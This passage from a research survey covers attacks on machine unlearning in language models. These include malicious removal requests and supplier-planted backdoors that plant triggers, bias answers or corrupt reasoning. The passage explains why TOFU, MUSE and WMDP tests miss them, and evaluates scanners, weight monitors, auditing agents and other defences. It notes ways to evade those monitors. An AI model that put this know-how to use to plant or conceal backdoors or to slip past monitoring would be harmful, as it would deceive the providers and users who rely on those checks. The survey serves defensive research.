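$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}^{\beta}}{r_{\text{old}}^{\beta}+r_{\text{new}}^{\beta}}\Big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{new}}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{old}}\mid x)\Big)$$

The first term in the large brackets is ordinary training on the new answer, and the second pushes the model away from the old one. If a requester can influence $y_{\text{new}}$, they can use a removal request to train the model on answers of their choice. They would no longer need to calculate gradients or find overlapping names. They could write replacements that favour a company, or include a phrase in some of the questions so that it becomes a trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this attack through a removal service, but it follows directly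 from the objective.

The endpoint study by Wang and colleagues suggests that the replacement answer would have most of the influence. They trained a Pythia model with DPO on general preference data and measured the effects of the preferred and rejected answers separately. On new prompts of the same kind, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its endpoints, and the rejected answers had no clear effect. On related prompts from another dataset, the preferred answers had more influence at first, but the rejected ones had more later. These experiments trained a model to be more helpful, so the balance could differ in unlearning.

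A provider can avoid the risk by using the same refusal for every request, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to say "I don't know" to common-sense questions too. Refusals can also reveal what the provider removed. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, questioned unlearned models and looked for unusual refusals. They identified the forgotten entities with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts, although they assumed the attacker already had a set of prompts the model still answered.

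These problems give providers a reason to prefer natural-sounding replacements. Somebody has to write those, and a requester who asks to correct a false statement would naturally supply the correct version. Even if the provider's model writes the replacement, it might work from text that the requester submitted. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that requesters give only a name, which would leave them much less room to influence the wording.

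Song and colleagues showed that outsiders can steer preference updates on a commercial model. They used OpenAI's DPO fine-tuning service to imitate an unlearning service, and raised GPT-4o's score on a measure of harmful answers by up to a factor of two. Customers of the fine-tuning service supply both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the result doesn't show that an unlearning service would give a requester the same control.

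### Which attacks have researchers tested?

The table covers attacks on language models. A blank cell means that the study didn't test that combination. The table leaves out Ren and colleagues' attack with everyday words, which they present as a weakness of fine-tuning-based unlearning in general. In the row for Shang and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole process, so success with NPO is weak evidence of what a requester could do.

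| Attack | GA | NPO | DPO with replacement answers | RMU and its variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester flips chosen answers and their reasoning (Chen and colleagues) | Worked on some targets | | | |
| Requester damages chosen answers (Chen and colleagues) | Worked | | | Worked |
| Requester damages a subject the request never names (Li and colleagues) | Worked | Worked | | |
| Requester weakens refusals (Song and colleagues) | Worked | Worked | Worked | |
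| Supplier plants a trigger that restores forgotten answers (Shang and colleagues) | | Worked | | Worked, but less well hidden |
| Supplier chooses the direction of a bias (Dang and colleagues) | | | | Worked |
| Requester writes the replacement answers | | | | |

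## Why do tests of forgetting miss the change?

Common tests of unlearning measure how a model performs on the forget set, on a retain set, or on a broad mix of general questions. A malicious request can change the model's behaviour on other inputs while barely changing these scores. In their survey, Ren and colleagues define utility as the ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set, but a benchmark covers only a tiny sample of those inputs.

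### What the common tests compute

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To measure forgetting, they calculate a truth ratio for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}P(\hat a_k\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

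Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the $\hat a_k$ are five wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents adjust for each answer's length in tokens. If the correct answer has an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. For a model that lacks this knowledge, the ratio is closer to 1.

TOFU's forget quality compares these ratios with those of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which is the score. A p-value close to 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. Forgetting two authors involves only 40 questions, so the gap must reach about 0.3 to push the p-value below 0.05. With 20 authors, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. A good score on the smallest task is therefore weak evidence about the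 forget set and no evidence about the model's behavior outside it. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the score also depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer the testers use.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods on the two-author task, and several reached a forget quality above 0.91. Yet 72.8% to 84.3% of adversarial prompts, such as role-play or multiple-choice questions, still recovered the forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. These rates are approximate, because human and automatic judgments agreed on only seven of the ten responses checked.

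TOFU's utility score combines three measures (answer probability, word overlap with the reference answer, and a version of the truth ratio) on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single low value pulls the score down sharply. If eight results are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. The score therefore drops noticeably when a whole category collapses, but a few wrong answers within a category have little effect because each of the nine results is itself an average.

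The three sets lie at increasing distances from the forget set, and accidental damage tends to fade with distance. In one test, scores fell sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for general facts. Deliberate damage doesn't have to follow this pattern, because a requester can target a subject that none of the sets covers.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, score forgetting in three ways. The verbatim and knowledge scores, described earlier, use only passages from the forget set and questions about it. Privacy leakage measures how well an outsider could distinguish the forget set from similar text that the model never trained on. The outsider's success is a number called the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the leakage score is

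$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score far from zero means that the model has forgotten too little or too much.

MUSE measures utility with questions about the retain set, which in the books version is a fan wiki about Harry Potter. A model could therefore get a perfect utility score without answering a single question on any other subject. (The supplier's backdoor that restored the Harry Potter novels got past these tests because none of the prompts contained the trigger.)

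WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). After successful unlearning, a model should score close to 25%, the same as guessing. To check general ability, testers usually add MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects.

### Why small changes don't show up

Suppose a malicious request flips 20 correct answers, and all 20 questions happen to be in a benchmark of 10,000. Accuracy falls by

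$$\frac{20}{10{,}000}=0.2\ \text{percentage points}$$

Honest unlearning requests often lower a benchmark score by more than that. RMU, for example, lowered a small model's MMLU score by one point. If the 20 questions aren't in the benchmark, which is far more likely, the score doesn't change.

Counting the individual answers that changed doesn't solve the problem. Suppose honest unlearning turns 300 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, for a net loss of 100. By chance alone, that net loss would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 22, so 20 extra errors wouldn't stand out.

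A hidden trigger is even harder to find by luck. If one prompt in a million contains it, the chance that a random audit of 10,000 prompts includes at least one is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, an auditor would need about three million prompts, and would still have to recognise the one bad answer among them. A secret phrase might never occur in ordinary traffic. Random audits work much better against everyday trigger words, such as those in Ren, Dai and colleagues' attack. A word that appears in one prompt in 200 would turn up about 50 times in an audit of 10,000.

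### Matching a retrained model isn't enough

An unlearned model can match a retrained one and still contain the change the attacker wanted. For any input, let $p_0$ be the probability that the original model gives to the correct answer, $p_u$ the probability after unlearning and $p_r$ the probability after full retraining. Then

$$p_u-p_0=(p_u-p_r)+(p_r-p_0)$$

Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model measures only $p_u-p_r$, the error in the unlearning procedure. The rest of the change, $p_r-p_0$, is the effect of removing the data, and a requester can make it large by choosing which genuine records to have removed.

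For example, a few dozen training reviews might use "unpretentious" as praise, and a requester might withdraw them all. The original model gives a favourable review containing the word a 0.9 probability of being positive. The unlearned and retrained models both give it 0.3. Comparing those two models shows no difference, even though the review's label has changed from positive to negative.

Triantafillou and colleagues call such effects cross-influence, meaning how much training on one example changes the model's chance of predicting another correctly. Removing examples with high cross-influence harms the model's predictions on other examples. Under the formal definition of unlearning, a good procedure should reproduce that harm.

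Camouflage attacks on image classifiers are the clearest case, because full retraining restored the backdoor. It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Chen and colleagues choose genuine examples by estimating how each one influences the attacker's target, but they didn't test a fully retrained model. Their estimate uses gradients from the existing model, which only roughly predict the effect of retraining.

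When a request contains altered text, a retrained model would not have been trained on the alterations, so comparing it with the unlearned model on the targeted inputs would reveal the attack. But the provider would have to know which inputs to test and would need a retrained model, which few providers have.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning, which helps clarify what a good score means. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples and should be judged against a model retrained without them, while unlearning removes a subject or behaviour and should be judged against a model retrained without any example of it. The two standards coincide in TOFU, where the forget set contains all the model's training data about the authors to be forgotten. They can differ in other cases. For instance, an outsider might be unable to tell that a model was trained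 on certain documents about a virus, even though the model retains information about the virus from other documents.

| Test | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget quality | Untraining: on forget-set questions, the model resembles one that never trained on those authors | All other behaviour |
| MUSE privacy leakage | Untraining: an outsider can't easily tell that the model trained on the forget set | Knowledge from other documents, and all other behaviour |
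| MUSE verbatim and knowledge scores | The model no longer recites the forget set or answers ordinary questions about it | Answers to prompts with a trigger |
| WMDP accuracy | Unlearning: the model fails standard questions on a hazardous subject | Whether a model that never learned the subject would do as badly |
| TOFU and MUSE utility, MMLU | Average performance on the tested questions has survived | Narrow changes and untested subjects |

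### Comparing the models before and after

A provider that keeps the original model can run both versions on inputs unrelated to the request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, already use a suitable measure for another purpose. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, they calculate

$$G=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

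where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If a one-token answer falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1, the gap is 2.2. Tiwary and colleagues want providers to be able to show users that a deletion took place, so they check how clearly the gap separates the forget set from the retain set. A malicious request could pass this audit, since it also changes the model's behaviour on the forget set. To look for side effects, a provider could instead calculate the gap for thousands of unrelated answers and read the ones that changed most. Nobody seems to have tried this against malicious requests.

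For sentiment and opinions, the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a model labels 5,000 reviews correctly before unlearning, and 100 of those labels change afterwards. Accuracy falls by two points whichever way the labels change. But if 90 change from negative to positive and only 10 change the other way, the model has probably become biased towards positive labels. Comparing the direction of changes also works for yes-or-no questions about companies, political parties or social groups, as long as the provider asks exactly the same questions each time.

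Honest unlearning can also cause a lopsided shift, so the provider would need to compare the result with the results of ordinary requests of similar size. A fixed set of questions would miss an attack on 20 chosen reviews unless the test included some of those reviews. As of December 2026, no published study seems to report a detection rate for this kind of check after a malicious removal request.

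The closest published audit concerns fine-tuning services, where the customer supplies the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model as an auditor. The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run benchmarks. It assessed eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

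| What the auditor could do | Share of malicious cases detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Use all the tools | 56.2% |

Questioning the two models was almost useless on its own, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. The auditor could find a cipher or a trigger phrase in the training data and then try it on the models. An unlearning provider can also read the forget set, but genuine records chosen for their gradients may contain no such clue. *From Anchors to Supervision* also warns that inspecting the forget set alone may not rule out a stealthy attack.

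Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. If the true rate were exactly 1% and 100 out of 100,000 removal requests were malicious, the auditor would catch about 56 of the malicious requests and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine, and each false alarm could delay a removal that someone has a legal right to.

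### Searching for triggers

A provider can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to get a model to repeat memorised poisoned training text, then looks for suspicious phrases that recur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

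This scanner might do worse on a trigger created by unlearning. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the forget-set text, so there may be no memorised trigger to recover, though no experiment has checked this. Even with ordinary backdoors, memorised text doesn't always appear in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

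The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives better results for BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Its average AUC was 0.98, meaning it would rank a random poisoned model above a random clean one 98% of the time. Competing scanners averaged 0.61. The backdoors in these tests made models produce a particular piece of text, often a whole sentence. A backdoor that only changes "negative" to "positive" would give such a scanner much less text to reconstruct.

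Auditors who can't see inside the model have a harder task. One method is to repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as the next prompt, hoping it will eventually produce a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found triggers in 7.0% of 142 rounds with a Qwen-3 model but only 0.5% of 190 rounds with Llama-3.2. A clean Llama model produced two false alarms in 193 rounds, more than the number of real finds on Llama.

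A provider can also examine how the weights changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the new ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Many tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares the scores with those from several clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A related test, which checks whether a model has a backdoor at all, wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes.

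None of Khilar's models had more than half a billion weights, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, not unlearning. An attacker who knew the method could also evade it, without weakening the backdoor, by adding a penalty to the training loss. A supplier could do this, but a requester doesn't control the loss and would probably find the method harder to evade.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor a model while it is in use. They find the main directions in which training changed the weights, then flag any text whose activations line up unusually strongly with one of those directions. The monitor flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger in eight of nine backdoor tests, and 67% in the ninth. It flagged fewer than 1% of normal conversations.

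They also tested the monitor on three models that had unlearned a subject or harmful behaviour. It flagged between 36% and 95% of responses on the removed material, with false alarms in at most 1.79% of normal conversations. Unlearning can therefore leave a detectable trace in the weights, but these updates were not malicious and covered broad subjects. A malicious side effect might be a much smaller part of the total change.

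The monitor also can't find a trigger that nobody uses. If a trigger appears once in a million prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the upper limit on the false-alarm rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of normal traffic the monitor has processed, so a busy service's rate would drop below 1% over time.

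### Testing the reasoning as well as the answer

The attacks by Chen and colleagues can corrupt a model's reasoning while its answers stay correct, or produce reasoning that agrees with a wrong answer. Testers therefore need to compare the reasoning with the input, not only with the answer.

A provider could compare a model's reasoning from before and after unlearning on a large scale by showing both versions to a second model, in random order, along with the original input. The second model would pick the version that makes more claims the input doesn't support. If it picked the newer version much more than half the time, the reasoning probably got worse, even if every final answer stayed the same. No published audit of unlearning seems to report a detection rate for a test like this.

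## What can a provider do about malicious requests?

A provider can avoid most of these attacks by not training its model on text that requesters submit, as the largest AI companies seem to do. A provider that unlearns on request can check what people send, ask them to submit less, change the unlearning objective, or check the model for damage afterwards, but researchers have rarely tested these defences against an attacker who knows about them.

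### Do large providers unlearn on request?

OpenAI lets people ask it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, requesters must supply links to chats where the information appears, detailed reasons and proof of identity. The company then weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It promises to change ChatGPT's responses but doesn't mention changing the model's weights. Changing the weights wouldn't always keep the information out, because ChatGPT can also find it by searching the web.

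OpenAI also acts before anyone complains. According to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company filters out websites that collect personal information and trains its models to refuse requests for private details. Its *Privacy designed with intelligence* likewise describes removing personal data from the model's outputs rather than from the model itself.

Anthropic asks for similar evidence, such as the prompt and a screenshot of the response. It doesn't link personal data in its training material to individuals, which limits its ability to find a particular person's data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* warns that requests about training data are complex to act on. Anthropic says it will make a reasonable effort to correct false personal details that Claude gives, but that this may not always be possible. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy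 Notice* directs people to a form where they can object to the use of their data or ask for a correction, but it doesn't explain how Google makes corrections.

All three companies also let users keep some of their chats out of later training. For example, Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), and Google doesn't train on temporary chats. These options don't remove anything from the current model.

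None of these companies describes a service that accepts a forget set from the public and trains a model on it, so an outside requester has no obvious way to carry out the attacks on language models described earlier. Huang and colleagues judged the current risk to be low because unlearning was not yet widely deployed. However, the companies' help pages give few technical details, and a company could update its weights using examples written by its own staff. Other providers may work differently, especially small firms that fine-tune open models on customers' data.

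The supplier's attack is possible today, because it needs only a published model and someone willing to download it. A contributor might also exploit the company's promise to leave deleted chats out of future training. They could let one model train on both poisoned and camouflage chats, then delete the camouflage before the company trains the next model. But this would offer little advantage over ordinary poisoning, since the company would presumably test the new model from scratch.

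### Checking that the model trained on the data

A provider that accepts forget sets could reject any data the model never trained on. Huang and colleagues showed the danger of accepting such data by attacking an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A request containing ten slightly altered training images lowered accuracy on the retain set by an average of 91 percentage points. They could also target one class while keeping the accuracy loss on the others below 10 points.

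An honest requester's copy may not match the stored file exactly, so Huang and colleagues imitated honest requests by saving training images as JPEGs at various quality levels. They then tried six ways to measure the distance between a submitted image and the original. Four used image hashes, short codes that change little when the image changes little. Another used LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how similar two images look, and the last compared them pixel by pixel.

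When the attacker could change the images freely, most checks separated malicious requests from honest ones fairly well, with an AUC above 0.7. Huang and colleagues then limited the size of the changes, as an attacker who expected the check would do. This weakened the attack slightly, but the AUC often fell well below 0.5. LPIPS, which had been highly effective, became the worst of the six checks.

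An AUC below 0.5 means the malicious images were typically closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies. Suppose an honest copy differs from the original by 5 units and a malicious one by 2. Any distance limit that accepts the honest copy also accepts the malicious one. The provider can't reverse the rule and reject close matches, because that would turn away people who submit exact copies.

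A better option is to use each submitted image only to search the training set, then unlearn the closest stored image. This keeps the attacker's alterations out of the update. In a language model, it should also keep out the computed strings from Chen and colleagues' stronger attack and the added words from Ren and colleagues' attack, though nobody seems to have tested this. The provider must keep a searchable copy of its training data, which creates its own privacy risk, and must turn away honest requesters whose data it can't find.

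Even a perfect match doesn't make a request safe, because the attacker can still choose which genuine examples to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten training images and unlearned each with gradient ascent. The model's error rate on the retain set was 3.8% after unlearning a typical set, but 30.9% after the worst one. A deliberate search could probably find an even more damaging set, though a provider would at least notice damage this broad. Accepting only the requester's own records would limit the attacker's choice, but it wouldn't stop a contributor who planted them in advance.

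### Screening the content

A provider can also look for suspicious text in the request. Ren and colleagues tested a simple filter against their own attack, which adds everyday words to the request so that they become a trigger. The filter removed the one-third of examples with the highest loss, since text the model predicts poorly may be abnormal.

The filter recovered only part of the lost performance. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, average ROUGE-L recall on questions with the added words was 0.64 after an honest request and 0.18 after the attack. Filtering raised it to 0.34. Polite questions are ordinary English, so the altered examples are not very improbable under the model. The filter would also hurt honest requesters, because the provider would discard a third of what they wanted removed.

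Counting how often words appear in a request might work better. When the request covered 20 invented authors, about 130 of its 400 questions contained an added word, far more often than most people would use it. But some honest requesters also repeat phrases, and an attacker who expected the count could vary the wording. No one seems to have tested this method.

Screening might catch gibberish strings more easily, but a request that contains genuine records, or only the names of permitted subjects, has nothing suspicious in it to detect.

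### Asking only for a name

*From Anchors to Supervision* describes MAGE, a method in which the requester supplies only a name and can add a short description if the name is ambiguous. MAGE then builds the forget set from what the model recalls.

MAGE asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the people, works and other entities mentioned in the responses. It scores each entity $v$ by how often it appears:

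$$s(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v\text{ appears in response }i]$$

For real people, MAGE keeps an entity if it appears in at least two of the ten responses. It then queries the model again about the person and each of these entities, gradually building a network of associations. It uses the strongest links to generate questions whose answer is the person's name, such as which novelist wrote a certain book. Unlearning acts only on the name in the answer. MAGE also generates questions about related people and works, which the provider uses as retain data.

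The main test used the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and averaged results for eight famous people. The table compares MAGE with forget sets that two other projects, RWKU and ELUDe, built from Wikipedia with help from a GPT-4 model. The test used the same unlearning method, NPO, for all three. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

| Source of the forget set | Knowledge of the person (lower is better) | Knowledge of related subjects | TriviaQA |
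|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| RWKU | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

MAGE removed the most knowledge of the person, but it also damaged knowledge of related subjects, and the quiz score fell by more than half. The ELUDe results show similar damage, so the cause is probably the strength of the unlearning and not the use of a name alone. Gradient ascent caused less forgetting and less damage.

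MAGE works less well for obscure people, who may be the most likely to make privacy requests. On TOFU's invented authors, NPO reduced recall of the forget set from 0.95 to 0.03 with the benchmark's own data, but only to 0.25 with MAGE. MAGE recovered details such as birthplace, awards and book titles, but missed others, including the parents' jobs. It also needs many queries, roughly 880 for a famous person and 140 for an invented author.

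A name-only system should stop attacks that depend on the wording or selection of the forget data, but the researchers tested only honest requests. An attacker can still choose the name, so the provider would need a further defence, such as SAUP, against Li and colleagues' proxy attack. The optional description also lets the attacker supply a little text, and someone who spread claims about a person online before training might influence what the model recalls.

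Requiring proof of identity, as OpenAI already does, would make it harder for attackers to exploit the choice of names. Li and colleagues' attack grew much stronger when the requester submitted up to 16 names per target, and few attackers could prove that they were, or represented, 16 different people. However, honest requesters must also hand over an identity document to protect their privacy.

### Keeping the forgetting within its subject

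Ren and colleagues also proposed a change to the unlearning objective, called scope-aware unlearning (SU). They join a question from the forget set to an ordinary question from the retain set and train the model to answer the ordinary one. If $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim\mathcal{D}_f,\;(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_f\oplus x)\big]$$

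where $\eta$ sets the strength of the added term.

The customer review example shows why this helps. The retain term couldn't correct the weight on the odd phrase because no review in the retain set contained it. SU puts the requester's text, including the phrase, next to ordinary examples with correct answers. Training then penalizes the model for reacting to the phrase, and the provider doesn't need to know what the phrase is.

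The table shows ROUGE-L recall when the models unlearned 20 invented authors, averaged over three methods: gradient difference, NPO and training the model to say "I don't know". It includes the high-loss filter and a repair that continues training on clean data after unlearning.

| Request and defence | Llama, questions with the added words | Llama, forget set | Mistral, questions with the added words | Mistral, forget set |
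|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no defence | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Malicious, no defence | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Malicious, high-loss filter | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Malicious, later training on clean data | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Malicious, SU | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

SU fully repaired the damage on Llama but less than half of it on Mistral. Further training on clean data also helped Llama but brought back much of the material the model was supposed to forget.

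It is uncertain how much SU would harm an honest requester, because the main results apply it only to malicious requests. In those tests, Llama forgot less with SU when the provider used gradient difference, with recall of the forget set rising from 0.01 to 0.20. Mistral's average recall on ordinary questions without the added words fell from 0.49 to 0.43. SU may also help honest users, since it trains the model to answer a question properly when the prompt also mentions something it has forgotten.

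Ren and colleagues didn't test SU against an attacker who knew about it. The added term includes the request's questions but not its answers, so a sensible next test would be to place words in the answers. SU also seems unlikely to stop Li and colleagues' attack, because a question about the damaged subject doesn't have to contain any of the requester's text.

### Proving that a deletion happened

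Tiwary and colleagues' audit measures how far an answer's log-probability drops after unlearning. They also scored eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, retained performance and resistance to outsiders who try to detect the deletion. No method did well on all four measures.

Their remedy has two stages. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until the average drop on each forget-set answer reaches a margin $m$, while holding the retain set near zero. With $G$ for the average drop on an answer and $g_t$ for the drop on one token, it minimises

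$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\max(0,\;m-G)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\big[h(g_t)\big]$$

where $h$ is a smoothed absolute value. They set $m$ to 6, which makes a typical token in a forgotten answer about 400 times less likely.

A gap this large could help outsiders detect the deletion, so GapVeil hides the gap. The original model drafts each response, and the system compares the two models' probabilities for that draft. If the drop is too large, the system rejects the draft, bans its content words and has the original model try again. With both stages available, an eight-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors improved on all four measures, averaged over the eleven methods. On MUSE's news articles, the retained-performance score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the forget and retain sets were so similar that the system rejected good answers too.

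These experiments included no malicious requests, and such requests could still pass the audit. GapVeil might limit some attacks by accident, because the unlearned model never writes the response and so an attacker can't use it to introduce a new sentence directly. But the attacker might still get a good answer rejected. In the review example, unlearning lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.14, a drop of 1.8 in log-probability. If that drop exceeded the threshold, GapVeil would ban "positive" and might leave "negative" as the only valid label.

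Honest requesters may also object that the original model still generates every response and that their data is still in its weights. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the widened gap to extract the deleted data, so the method isn't suitable for openly published models.

### Removing one backdoor to disable others

When a provider suspects a hidden trigger but can't find it, removing a different backdoor may help. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in six models from three families, with one to eight billion weights. Two of the models already had language-switching backdoors from their original training. Each trigger was three rare words. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or made the model print one of two fixed sentences.

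In one experiment, a backdoor was removed by training the model on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples. The text after the trigger continued normally, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Like the repair that Chapagain and colleagues designed to avoid trigger shifting, this method shows the model the right behaviour instead of only penalising the wrong one. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough.

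In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not disable it. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence were much harder to disable this way, and their average attack success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor.

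Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how two removals change the model's activations. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ makes to component $\ell$ on texts with a given trigger, the distance between removals $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

A backdoor usually stopped working once another removal came close enough to the backdoor's own removal. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93 across the backdoors. Some correlation is expected, because two models that both ignore a trigger should process triggered text similarly. A provider also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger.

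Bouger and colleagues suggest that a provider could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's backdoor. This should do little harm to honest requesters if the model's general performance holds up, as it did in the experiments. However, all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to survive the procedure, but they didn't test one, nor did they test backdoors created by unlearning.

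### Which attackers does each defence stop?

Checks on incoming requests can't stop these attacks, because a supplier runs the unlearning. Someone who downloads the model can try the backdoor removal, but it may not work on Shang and colleagues' trigger, which restores forgotten answers. Entries with "should" or "might" are inferences from how the defence works.

| Defence | Requester | Contributor | Supplier | Tested against an attacker who expects it? |
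|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare submissions with the training data | Stops crude alterations, misses small ones | No | No | Yes, on images, and it usually failed |
| Unlearn the stored copy instead | Should stop alterations, but not careful selection | No | No | Only with random selections of genuine images |
| Remove high-loss examples | Weakens the everyday-word attack | Untested | No | No |
| Accept only a name | Should stop altered text, but not well-chosen names | Should stop deletion of chosen records | No | No |
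| SU | Stops or weakens the everyday-word attack | Untested | No | No |
| GapWiden and GapVeil | Might limit new wording, but not rejected answers | Untested | No | No |
| Remove another backdoor | Untested | Might disable a planted trigger | Might work if the downloader does it | No |

The name-only rule stops a contributor only if the provider refuses every other kind of removal. Such a policy would be hard to reconcile with privacy law, which also lets people withdraw particular records.
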